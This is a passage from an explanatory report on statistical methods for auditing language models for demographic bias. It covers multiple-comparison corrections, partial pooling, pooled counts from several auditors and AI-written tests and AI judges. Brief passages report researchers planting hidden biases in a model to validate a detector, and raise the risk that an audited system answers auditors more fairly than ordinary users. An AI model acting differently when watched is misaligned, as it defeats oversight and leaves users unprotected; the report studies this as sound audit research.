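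Some choices, such as the wording of the instructions, apply to the whole audit, so testing more résumés does not average out their effects. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, asking each question three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and then on more wordings. Error from these choices matters most for claims about a model in general, and much less to an employer that always uses one set of instructions.

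### The cost of 155 comparisons

So far the auditor has made one comparison. The five attributes in the earlier example form 155 two-attribute groups. If the auditor tests each group at the 5% level, about eight ($155 \times 0.05$) will look unfairly treated even if the model treats everyone the same.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Each comparison then has to be significant at the 0.032% level, so 3.60 replaces 1.96 in the formulas.

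| Smallest gap to detect | Answers per group, one comparison | Answers per group, 155 comparisons | Matched pairs, one comparison | Matched pairs, 155 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,940 | 312 | 784 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 10,940 | 870 | 2,180 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 98,500 | 7,850 | 19,700 |

(The table assumes rates near 50%, 80% power and disagreement in 10% of pairs.)

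With 155 times as many comparisons, the correction multiplies the answers needed per group by only 2.5, whereas looking for a one-point gap instead of a five-point one multiplies them by 25. About 118,000 answers, spread evenly, would give 3,940 to each of the smallest groups, the 30 combinations of race and religion. Collecting that many is practical when a language model gives short answers, but not when human managers must read every summary. The 7,200 answers in the earlier example give each of these groups 240, enough to detect a gap of about 13 points in a single comparison and 20 points after the correction.

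An auditor has to count every comparison, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026) applied this rule to a published ranking of nine older models on 14,042 questions, using *evalci*, a free program for these calculations. Adjacent models in the ranking differed by 0.8 to 6.2 points. After a correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could have been due to chance. The program used Holm's method, which gives the same protection as Bonferroni but relaxes the threshold slightly after each comparison that passes.

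### Flagging groups and clearing them

An employer searching for problems may accept a few false alarms if most of its findings are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, meaning the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no disparity exists, and ranks the values from smallest to largest. For a 10% limit and 155 groups, the auditor finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is no more than $0.10 \times k/155$, and flags the first $k$ groups. The auditor can flag 20 groups if the twentieth p-value is at most about 1.3%, whereas Bonferroni requires each flagged group's p-value to be at most 0.032%. About two of the 20 flags might be false, but the limit holds on average over many audits, so a particular audit can do worse.

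In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that flagging a group and certifying that the model performs adequately for it need different protection against error. Wrongly flagging a group leads to an unnecessary investigation, while wrongly certifying one can leave people exposed to unfair treatment. They therefore control the false discovery rate for flags, which is the expected proportion of flags that are wrong, but require a stated probability, such as 95%, that all certificates are correct.

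Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to certify many groups. They repeatedly draw new samples from the audit data and record the largest error across all the groups each time. The auditor then gives every group's estimate a margin wide enough to cover the largest error in 95% of the samples. These margins can be narrower than Bonferroni's because the estimates for overlapping groups tend to be wrong together. Tiny groups have such large errors that they would widen every group's margin, so Cherian and Candès scale the errors by group size, which still leaves small groups with wide margins. In one simulation with a 10% limit on false certificates, the method certified 15% of the qualifying groups from 100 observations and 71% from 1,600.

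They applied both methods to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, grouped by race, sex and age. At a 10% false-discovery rate, they flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average. These included nearly every group aged under 25, and among Black defendants the disparity was concentrated in the young. They also certified, with 90% confidence, that high-risk labels were correct at least 1.87 points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

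Later work has refined the flagging step. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates the p-values differently and also limits the expected share of false flags. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a disparity exceeds a limit set in advance rather than whether it differs from zero. They offer a strict test for formal accusations and, for early warnings, more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms.

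Testing against a limit takes more data. Suppose the employer allows a gap of three points and the true gap is five. Showing that a gap exists takes 1,570 answers per group, but showing that it exceeds three points takes about 7,730, because the excess is only two points. If the true rates are equal, the employer needs about 3,430 answers per group to show that men's rate is less than three points above women's. An audit that finds no significant gap with 1,570 answers per group therefore doesn't establish that the model is within the limit.

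### Borrowing strength from other groups

Some real groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the minimum size. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group 6% of the time by chance, so a group of four can never fail a test at the 5% level. If the model rejects 80% of applicants, a group needs at least 14 members to be able to fail. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same 15-point gap in groups of different sizes and detected it in about 9% of trials with five people and 95% with 120. It recommends treating a group without a significant result as unresolved, and lists pooling data across groups as one possible response.

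Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has fewer answers. If a group's observed rate is $r$, the overall rate is $\bar{p}$ and the groups' true rates typically vary by $\tau$ around it, the estimate is

$$\bar{p} + w\,(r - \bar{p}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}$$

Take a group with 25 answers and a rate of 60%, where the overall rate is 50% and $\tau$ is five points. The weight is

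$$w = \frac{0.0025}{0.0025 + 0.01} = 0.2$$

so the estimate is 52%. With 400 answers the weight would rise to 0.8 and the estimate to 58%.

Moving the estimate this far makes sense if the assumptions hold. With 25 answers, the observed rate is typically wrong by ten points, twice the real variation between groups. Pooling cuts the typical error to about 4.5 points. It also stops an auditor from ranking groups by luck, since the smallest groups would otherwise fill both ends of the list.

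But the same calculation can hide a real disparity. In the earlier hiring example, a model recommended four of 40 Black women (10%) and 40% of applicants overall. With a five-point spread, partial pooling would estimate the Black women's rate at 31%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to nine. With a 15-point spread, or with ten times as many Black women and the same 10% rate, the estimate would be about 16%. The auditor usually estimates the spread from the groups themselves, so if a model treats 154 groups alike and one terribly, the estimated spread will be small and pooling will pull that one group's rate towards the others. An auditor should publish the raw rates beside the pooled ones, and collect more answers wherever the two differ by enough to change the decision.

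### Choosing questions from earlier answers

An auditor can also collect fewer answers by stopping early on questions already settled. Arcuschin and colleagues tested many possible influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models, doubling the number of inputs at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly would normally add false alarms, since five checks at the 5% level raise the chance of one to about 14%. They therefore required very strong evidence at early stages and relaxed the threshold later. They also dropped any influence with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the model calls.

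Ajarra and Basu's program, ALeBi, from September 2026, goes further by choosing individual questions. Each query contains one person from every group, and the reply reveals only how the model's decisions on them differ. For a man and a woman applying for a loan, the reply would show whether the model favoured him, favoured her or treated them alike, but if it treated them alike, the reply would not show whether it approved or refused both. The program keeps a list of possible patterns of unequal treatment, asks only about cases for which the remaining patterns predict different replies, and crosses off those that don't fit the reply. Ajarra and Basu prove that reconstructing the whole model from such replies is computationally hard in general.

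How much this saves depends on which patterns of unequal treatment are possible. If unequal treatment begins at some unknown income and affects everyone above it, each question in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of the remaining starting points, so ten questions are enough for 1,000 of them. If instead a disparity could affect any one of 1,000 comparisons and no others, each answer of "alike" rules out only one possibility, and the auditor may have to ask nearly all 1,000 questions. Ajarra and Basu measure this complexity with the multi-star number, which is the size of the largest set of comparisons in which disparities can be isolated in this way. They prove that choosing questions carefully works when this number is finite, and give an example in which it is finite but the corresponding number for reconstructing the model is infinite.

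ALeBi was tested on small classifiers, such as linear models and random forests, trained on three datasets covering criminal defendants, German borrowers and students. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated the largest gap between groups more accurately than random sampling or reconstruction did, although reconstruction was essentially perfect when it identified the right model. On the defendants' data, ALeBi's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier method designed for linear models.

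Results like these come from a much simpler setting than an audit of a language model. The classifiers read a fixed set of columns and always give the same answer to the same case, while a language model reads free text and may answer the same prompt differently each time. One stray answer could make the basic program rule out the correct pattern. The multi-star number also can't be used to set a query budget for the employer's résumé screener, because nobody has a manageable list of the ways a language model might treat groups unequally. The early-stopping method saves fewer queries but doesn't need such a list.

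### Pooling counts from several auditors

A single hospital may never see 430 emergencies from a small ethnic group, but 20 hospitals together might. They can't freely exchange patients' messages, but they can compute many fairness measures without doing so. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auditopus, in which each auditor tests the model on its own cases and shares only four counts: how many people it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a "yes".

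Adding the auditors' counts together works better than averaging their gaps. In one experiment, 20 auditors used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect toxic comments. Across the whole dataset, it flagged 21% of comments mentioning Christians and 44% of those mentioning Muslims. When the auditors held similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates of this gap spanned 14 points. When their collections were very uneven, the span grew to 181 points out of a possible 200, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. In both cases, the summed counts gave the correct gap for the whole dataset.

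However, the right answer for the whole dataset may not be what an auditor wants. Suppose one employer tests 900 men and 100 women and the model recommends half of each, while another tests 100 men and 900 women for a more selective job and the model recommends 20% of each. Neither employer finds a gap, but in the combined data the model recommends 47% of men and 23% of women. Those rates are correct across both employers, but they don't show that the model treats men and women differently when they apply for the same job, so the employers should also compare men and women within each job.

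Sharing counts also requires trust, because nobody can check another auditor's cases. Auditopus collects the counts in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose new counts don't fit their own earlier ones. It doesn't penalise auditors for differing from the majority, since an honest hospital may have unusual patients.

Biswas and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies. They treated a gap of up to five points as fair and added between one and 19 dishonest auditors to 20 honest ones. When the audit gave everyone's counts equal weight, it wrongly declared the model fair in 97% of runs. Using the median of the auditors' rates reduced this to 24%, and Auditopus reduced it to 3%. Auditopus had an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 15.8 without protection. All of its wrong verdicts came from the case closest to the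 limit, which had a true gap of 6.3 points. It failed in 9% of runs there.

The true gap exceeded five points in every test case, so the experiments don't show how often Auditopus would flag a fair model as unfair. The largest gap was in health care, where the model labelled 30% of the women and 3% of the men as nurses. The experiments measured only demographic parity, so part of that gap may reflect people's real jobs. Pooling protects against dishonest auditors, but every calculation in this section would be misleading if the audited party gave auditors fairer answers than it gives everyone else.

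### Cells that nobody chose to test

Collecting 1,570 answers for each of the 360,000 cells in the earlier example would take 565 million answers. Even then, the auditor would know nothing about caste, an eleventh language or a 51st use, which were not on the list. More answers reduce the uncertainty only in the cells they come from. Doubling the 1,570 answers per group in one comparison lowers the smallest detectable gap from 5 points to 3.5. An auditor who can already detect a gap that matters there will often learn more by collecting the second 1,570 from an untested cell.

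## Using AI models to write tests and score answers

The earlier example of 50 uses in 10 languages has 500 pairings of a use with a population. If a team of experts needs two weeks to build a context-specific test for each pairing, it will take about 20 years to finish, and by then people will be using models for other things. Anthis and colleagues conclude that no realistic amount of human effort can cover every context. They suggest having AI models write tests, simulate people and score answers. This is cheap. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), generating questions about sex, race and religion cost roughly $150 per attribute, and testing a new model on them costs about $8 for each. But mistakes by the models doing this work can make the audited model look fairer or less fair than it is.

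### From scenario to score

Suppose the school wants to know whether its mathematics tutor explains things equally well to every pupil. A model could draft a pupil's question about fractions, make copies with different names or dialects, and discard any that sound implausible. It could then play the pupil in a conversation with the tutor, and a model judge could compare the explanations.

Models can skew an audit when they write the tests. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) presents tools that write matched pairs of prompts, run them and score the answers. When the researchers let models choose the attributes, GPT-4o and others repeatedly chose a few, such as "non-binary" and "bisexual", so the researchers compiled their own list. GPT-4o mini then used this list to write thousands of pairs. Two people reviewed 670 pairs in which a model judge had found bias, and 57 of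 these had faulty prompts. For example, adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for personal development tips changes what the user is asking for, so a different answer is not evidence of bias. Names also caused problems, because some models took "Krishna" or "Moses" to mean the religious figure.

A second model can remove many such faults before the test, as GPT-5.2 did for ComFair, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of combined attributes. Experts approved 93.5% of the ComFair items they reviewed. If that rate holds for all 479,066 items, about 31,000 are still faulty. These faults mostly add noise if they are spread evenly across groups, but they can create or hide a gap between groups if they are concentrated in one.

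Simulated users are harder to check. A model playing a pupil who reads poorly may write clearer messages than a real pupil would, which would make the AI tutor being tested look better than it is.

### Searching for unknown biases

Models can also suggest what to test. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar applications, shows 30 of them to a language model and prompts it to list features that might affect the decision. For each suggestion, a model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it. The program then counts how often the audited model's decision changes. It reports a feature only if the decisions shift significantly and the audited model's explanations rarely cite that feature as a reason, so someone reading the explanations would probably miss the influences it reports.

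The program rediscovered preferences for women and minority applicants that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found some that they had not tested:

| Feature | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal writing | Loan approval | +3.3 and +4.4 points in two Gemma 3 models |
| Proficiency in English | Loan approval | +2.1 to +4.8 points in three models |
| Ability to speak Spanish | Interview for a software job | +4.0 points in QwQ-32B |

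The job description did not mention languages, and a follow-up comparison suggested that QwQ-32B was responding to more than the ability to speak a second language. Arcuschin and colleagues call any such systematic shift a "bias" and leave the user to decide whether it is unfair. A lender would have trouble defending a preference for formal prose, which may stand in for schooling or class.

To check that the program worked, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was instructed to state openly. The researchers also ran the loan test on a smaller Gemma model five times. The program found a gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English in four runs, and no two runs contradicted each other. These checks are good evidence that the program can find a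 bias once a person or model has proposed it, but they can't show how many biases the proposing model missed.

Staab and colleagues searched for whole questions instead of single features. GPT-5 mini wrote a question in versions for each group, a second model answered each version three times, and GPT-5 mini judged the answers. The program then wrote more questions on topics that had produced biased answers. If the judge rates the bias $b$, the relevance of the attribute to the question $r$, and the model's open discussion of the bias $a$, each from 1 to 5, a question's score is

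$$b \times \frac{6-r}{5} \times \frac{6-a}{5}$$

The score is halved when the difference comes from a refusal to answer one group. An answer with a bias rating of 4 scores 4 if sex is irrelevant to the question and the answer doesn't discuss the bias, but only 0.8 if the answer discusses it fully. Staab and colleagues added these terms because judges kept mistaking a discussion of bias for bias itself.

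The search went through about 25,000 questions. The researchers reviewed 736 high-scoring ones by hand, kept 407 and rejected the rest, mostly for being repetitive. One of the 407 asks for an email proposing how three founders should divide a company. Grok 4 proposed 40% for a male user and an equal split for a female user. More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of nine leading models of 2025. That figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users meet bias, because the search kept only questions that had already produced biased answers from other models. Replacing the stated attributes with names lowered the average score by about 40%.

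### How closely judges match people

Deciding whether two emails differ unfairly requires judgement, unlike counting loan approvals. Several studies have compared AI models' judgements with people's on such questions.

| Study | The judge's task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Romero-Arjona and colleagues | Decide whether a pair of answers shows bias | 78% for the best single judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rate bias before and after adding an attribute | Same direction of change in 35 of 40 comparisons |
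| Staab and colleagues | Rate the bias in a set of answers from 1 to 5 | Differed from a person about as much as two people differed from each other |

Another benchmark, *AccessEval* (2025), tests disability bias and reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between model judges and human ratings.

These figures overstate how well the judges perform. In the first study, people found bias in only 35% of the pairs, so a judge that always answered "no bias" would have been right 65% of the time. Romero-Arjona and colleagues report that 92% of the bias their judge flagged in a later test was real. That figure excludes 86 of the 670 flagged pairs, which had faulty prompts or unusable answers. Both reviewers had marked 80% of all the flagged pairs as biased before discussing their disagreements. Neither number shows how much bias the judge missed, because the reviewers saw only flagged pairs.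 In the earlier comparison, the same judge, Llama 3.3 70B, missed a third of the biased pairs in the tests designed for side-by-side scoring. When it saw only one answer from each pair, it missed 80%.

The human ratings also have problems. Staab and colleagues recruited 75 people online, and 26 failed a check that required them to recognise two identical summaries as the same. Because the full answers often ran to a page, the raters read summaries written by a language model instead, so they could not react to any slant in tone that the summaries left out.

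### What agreement on direction leaves out

In 33 of ComFair's 40 comparisons, people found that the added word made the text more biased, so a judge that always answered that bias rose would have matched them almost as often as GPT-5.2 did. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with GPT-5.2 in 32 of the 40 comparisons, the same number as a judge that always answered "rise" would have. It agreed on 27 of GPT-5.2's 32 rises but only five of its eight falls.

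Judges can also agree on the direction of a change and disagree about its size. These are changes in the average bias rating, on a scale of about 100:

| Model and added word | GPT-5.2 | People | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "White" | +7.5 | +8.0 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, "Black" | −9.2 | −5.6 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning), "male" | +3.1 | +10.1 | +13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat), "Black" | +4.4 | +3.6 | −2.7 |

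Across all 40 comparisons, GPT-5.2 and the human raters differed by 2.2 points on average, while the average change that GPT-5.2 measured was only 4.1 points. Some of the difference may be because people rated only a sample of the answers. But an auditor who has set a limit of five points needs an accurate measure of the size of the change. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 would pass if GPT-5.2 rated the answers but fail if people did.

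The overall level of the scores matters when an employer compares models. On the original gender prompts, GPT-5.2 rated Llama 3.3 70B as more biased than GPT-5 mini (29.0 to 24.5), but people rated Llama as less biased (18.5 to 26.1). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that high agreement can hide differences in scores, and that language models grade essays more harshly than people do.

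If a judge is harsher to one group than another, an audit can report a disparity that doesn't exist, and the judge's correlation with human ratings won't reveal the error. Harshness that is equal across groups does little damage to the comparison. Suppose people's ratings of answers to two groups have the same average and a standard deviation of one point. A judge gives the same ratings, but takes 0.3 points off every answer to the second group. Its correlation with people is still 0.99, yet the audit reports a false gap of 0.3 points. This could easily happen if answers to one group are in a dialect that the judge handles badly.

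A model that scores consistently can still be wrong. In the tests by Romero-Arjona and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave the same verdict on every pair all three times and was wrong about a quarter of them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that two small judge models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's.

### How the test-writer can change the ranking

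Even a perfect judge can score only the answers it receives, which depend on who wrote the questions. In a 2024 experiment, Zollo and colleagues had seven language models each write 1,000 question templates meant to provoke offensive answers about a group. They then asked four chatbots the questions about women and counted the offensive replies.

Llama 3 8B was clearly the worst of the four chatbots across all seven test-writers, but it appeared to be the best when Mistral 7B was the only test-writer. A developer who chose only Mistral 7B to write the tests, a reasonable choice at the time, could have published an honest result and deployed the worst chatbot.

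The experiment used small models that few people would choose now, and it measured offensive answers about women without comparing them with answers about men. But the problem isn't specific to old models. Each model that writes tests tends to produce its own style of question, and a chatbot may do well on one style and badly on another. Adding more questions from the same model would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

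Staab and colleagues reduced a related risk by developing their questions against six models and then testing nine others. Models did no worse on questions developed against a model from their own family. But GPT-5 mini wrote all the questions in that search, so this check can't show whether a different writer would have changed the ranking.

### Shared blind spots

An AI judge trained on much the same text as the audited model may score answers containing the same stereotypes as normal. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call "bias all the way down", but argue that people can't do the work by hand and that AI tools will improve along with the models they test.

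A more accurate judge model will make fewer mistakes, but it may share more of the remaining ones with the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models were individually accurate or came from the same developer. Judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*.

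Correlated mistakes limit what an auditor gains from adding judges. In the Meta-Fair tests, the three models in the best group were right 73%, 78% and 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 84% of the time. The actual vote was right 79% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model.

The objection is much stronger against using models to score answers than against using them to search for biases. If a model proposes a bias that doesn't exist, an auditor can refute it by running some queries and counting loan decisions. But no later step corrects the mistake when a model used as a judge misses a stereotype. An auditor can therefore reasonably use AI to look for disparities in cells that would otherwise go untested, then have people confirm what it finds. A judge's finding of no bias deserves less trust, especially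 for groups where nobody has compared the judge's scores with people's.

### Checking the models that do the work

An auditor should use judges from different developers and report their scores separately, because an average would hide cases where one judge found a rise and another found a fall. People can then read the answers on which the judges disagree. It also helps to hide from the judges which answer went to which group. Eloundou and colleagues found that this improved their judge's performance, and they ran every comparison in both orders. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a way to search for a judge's biases. The method alters answers in ways known to sway judges, has another model suggest further biases from the results, and keeps those that are confirmed on separate test data.

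People should also score a sample of answers from every group, including answers on which the AI judges agree, because the judges can all make the same mistake. This human scoring is expensive because it requires large samples. If a judge is wrong about 20% of the time, detecting a five-percentage-point difference in its error rate between two groups takes about 1,000 human-scored answers from each. A sample of 200 per group would reliably reveal only differences of about 11 points or more. The raters should include members of the groups concerned, who may notice condescension that others miss.

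An auditor should also include placebo edits, such as the word "standing" in ComFair's multiple-choice test. That word raised Qwen3-235B's F1 by 0.022, more than either "White" or "Black" did. Without that comparison, an auditor might have attributed the small changes in the model's F1 to race.

Zollo and colleagues recommend writing tests by several methods and publishing the code, the prompts and the names of the models that wrote the questions. Others can then repeat the audit with a different model writing the tests and check whether the ranking changes. Publication also lets a provider train its model on the questions, so the auditor should hold back a new set of questions for the next test.

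## Whether a result in one setting predicts another

The evidence gives only a little support for predicting a model's disparities in one setting from its results in another. If such predictions were reliable, an auditor could skip most of the 360,000 cells in the earlier example, an employer that had tested its screener on warehouse jobs could use it for office jobs without a new test, and a school could rely on a provider's benchmark scores. When recent chat models make yes-or-no decisions about people, their disparities tend to favour the same groups from one task to the next. But the size of a disparity depends heavily on the details of the use, and a model with no disparity in one test often has one in another.

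### From short tests to realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard test of gender and occupation with three tasks that people give language models in practice. The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities it assigns to a list of male words and to a list of female words as the next word. In the realistic tasks, models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, such as accountant, a short profile of someone in that occupation for product designers, and a paragraph about such a person for English learners. The researchers used 40 occupations, half of them held mostly by women, and generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task. They classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

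They scored each model in three ways. If $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ are the male and female shares for occupation $o$, and $p^s_o$ and $p^a_o$ are the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype, then

$$\text{neutrality} = \operatorname{mean}\,|p^m_o - p^f_o|, \qquad \text{skew} = \operatorname{mean}\,(p^m_o - p^f_o), \qquad \text{stereotype} = \operatorname{mean}\,(p^s_o - p^a_o)$$

A model that wrote only about men would score 1 on neutrality, 1 on skew and 0 on stereotype. A model that matched every occupation on the list to its stereotypical gender, making every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman, would score 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype.

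The researchers then ranked the models by each score and calculated the rank correlation between the standard test and each realistic test. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Profiles for designers | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
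| Paragraphs for English learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12. Results on the realistic tasks did not predict each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18 between pairs of tasks. Someone using the standard test to choose among three sizes of Llama 2 would have picked the middle one, which was the least biased in three of the nine realistic results, the number expected by chance.

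These correlations are imprecise because the standard test needs word probabilities, which were available for only seven of the nine models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant. The study therefore makes a close match very unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also used old models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, and covered only men and women.

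The standard test itself may be part of the problem. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts, scores varied more within the standard test than within any of the realistic tasks. A test whose scores change with slight rewording can't predict much about results in other settings.

Similarly, *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias by background, gender and age when models made decisions, but very little when they wrote summaries. An auditor who tested only the summaries would have passed models whose decisions were biased. Even when summaries look similar across groups, whoever reads them may still make unequal decisions, as the social-work applications showed.

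### Adding the details of a real employer

Even when the task stays the same, a few extra lines in the prompt can bring back a disparity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in cues to race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally, as Tamkin and colleagues' findings about such instructions would suggest. Disparities returned when the researchers added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

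| Prompt | Models | Gap in interview rates, favouring Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open-weight models | About 2 points or less |
| With Meta's details | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| With Meta's details, yes or no only | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | The same three | None measurable |
| As above, but accepting only the top 10% | The same, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 | The gap returned |

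(Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10%, so it could not show a gap.)

The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some combinations of model, details and instruction. They always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted phrases from Meta's description, such as "people from all backgrounds", that they suspected were responsible.

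An employer can't assume that an anti-bias instruction that works in a short prompt will also work in a longer one. Such instructions may still reduce the gaps, but the main results all include one, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been without it. The results are also limited to résumés from information technology, and mostly to prompts without full job descriptions.

Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in another realistic test, which used 6,007 real job postings with the firm's name and location. The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was about three points. Their prompts did not describe the company's culture or include an instruction about bias. Both studies found gaps in the same direction, but they would give an employer very different estimates of the harm.

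The wording of a job advertisement can also affect results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement used language that subtly discouraged some groups, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. The wording changed the gap between races, but the gap between men and women of the same race never exceeded 0.16 points. An employer that rewrites its advertisements may therefore need to test for racial differences again, even if the results for gender barely change.

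### Why two hiring studies point in opposite directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite pattern. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to find the résumés closest to a job description. They put 120 names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked which names appeared among the closest matches. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men did worse than the other group in every test. These are percentages of statistical tests, so they don't show how many applicants would lose an interview.

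The directions may differ for at least three reasons. The first is training. The three embedding models descend from Mistral 7B and learned mainly to place matching texts close together. Chat models get further training in how to respond to people, and in the study by Karvonen and Marks they also had instructions not to discriminate. Mistral Small 24B, a chat model from the same company, favoured Black applicants by 11 points. The successive OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested also fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white applicants, GPT-4o mini favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. But release dates alone can't prove that changes in training caused the reversal.

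The choice of names is another possible reason. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Matching the names by frequency in a different way could change which race the models favoured in most tests, so the 85.1% may partly reflect how common the names were.

Finally, a name has more influence on an embedding when there is less other text. Shortening the résumés increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. A chat model that answers a question about a résumé may not respond to length in the same way. The two studies differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

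An employer could use an embedding model to draw up a shortlist and a chat model to choose whom to interview. The two preferences probably wouldn't cancel out, because a Black applicant whom the embedding model leaves off the shortlist gets no benefit from the chat model's preference.

### Changing the cue, the conversation or the settings

The choice of attribute cue can reverse a result for the same model and task. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two open-weight models on medical, legal and salary questions, with seven or eight cues for each attribute. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model, task and attribute, the direction of the gap depended on the cue. Many of these reversals were tiny. For GPT-5.2's salary answers, the ratio of women's results to men's ranged only from 0.999 to 1.007. On legal questions,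 though, the same model's ratio of Black to white results ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, so an auditor could have reported either a disadvantage or an advantage for Black users, depending on the cue.

Earlier exchanges in a conversation can also affect the result. In a 2024 experiment, Zollo and colleagues put 1,000 hostile questions about gay people, written by language models, to small chatbots and counted the toxic replies. They asked each question either at the start of a conversation or after one, three or five exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma 2 2B gave more toxic replies than the larger Gemma 2 9B when the hostile question came first, but consistently fewer when it followed other exchanges. The effect varied with the chatbot, the subject of the conversation and the model that wrote the questions.

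The experiment measured offensiveness towards one group, not a difference between groups, and the researchers assembled the conversations from existing questions and generated answers instead of using real ones. The result still gives the school a reason for caution, because its pupils will mostly make awkward remarks in the middle of a lesson, and a test that starts with the remark may rank possible tutors in the wrong order.

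Users can also change a model's settings after an audit. Zollo and colleagues generated pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women with the image model Stable Diffusion 3 at different guidance scales. A higher scale makes pictures follow the request more closely but vary less. At a scale of 3, a classifier gave the four groups similar scores for sexualised content. From 7 upwards, the pictures of Latina women scored far higher than the rest. The classifier may itself be biased, but a constant bias would have appeared at every setting. The researchers also mention temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are, but did not test it.

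### Disparities that do carry over

The best evidence that a result in one setting predicts results in another comes from Arcuschin and colleagues. Their program searched for factors that influenced models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions but were absent from the models' stated reasoning. It found 22 significant effects of gender across the three tasks, all favouring women. All 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

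| Model | Tasks with an unmentioned preference for women | Tasks with an unmentioned preference for minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hiring, loans, admissions | None |
| GPT-4.1 | Hiring, loans, admissions | Hiring, admissions |
| QwQ-32B | Hiring, loans, admissions | Hiring, loans |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hiring | Hiring, loans, admissions |
| Gemma 3 12B | Loans | Hiring, admissions |
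| Gemma 3 27B | Hiring | Admissions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Loans | Hiring |

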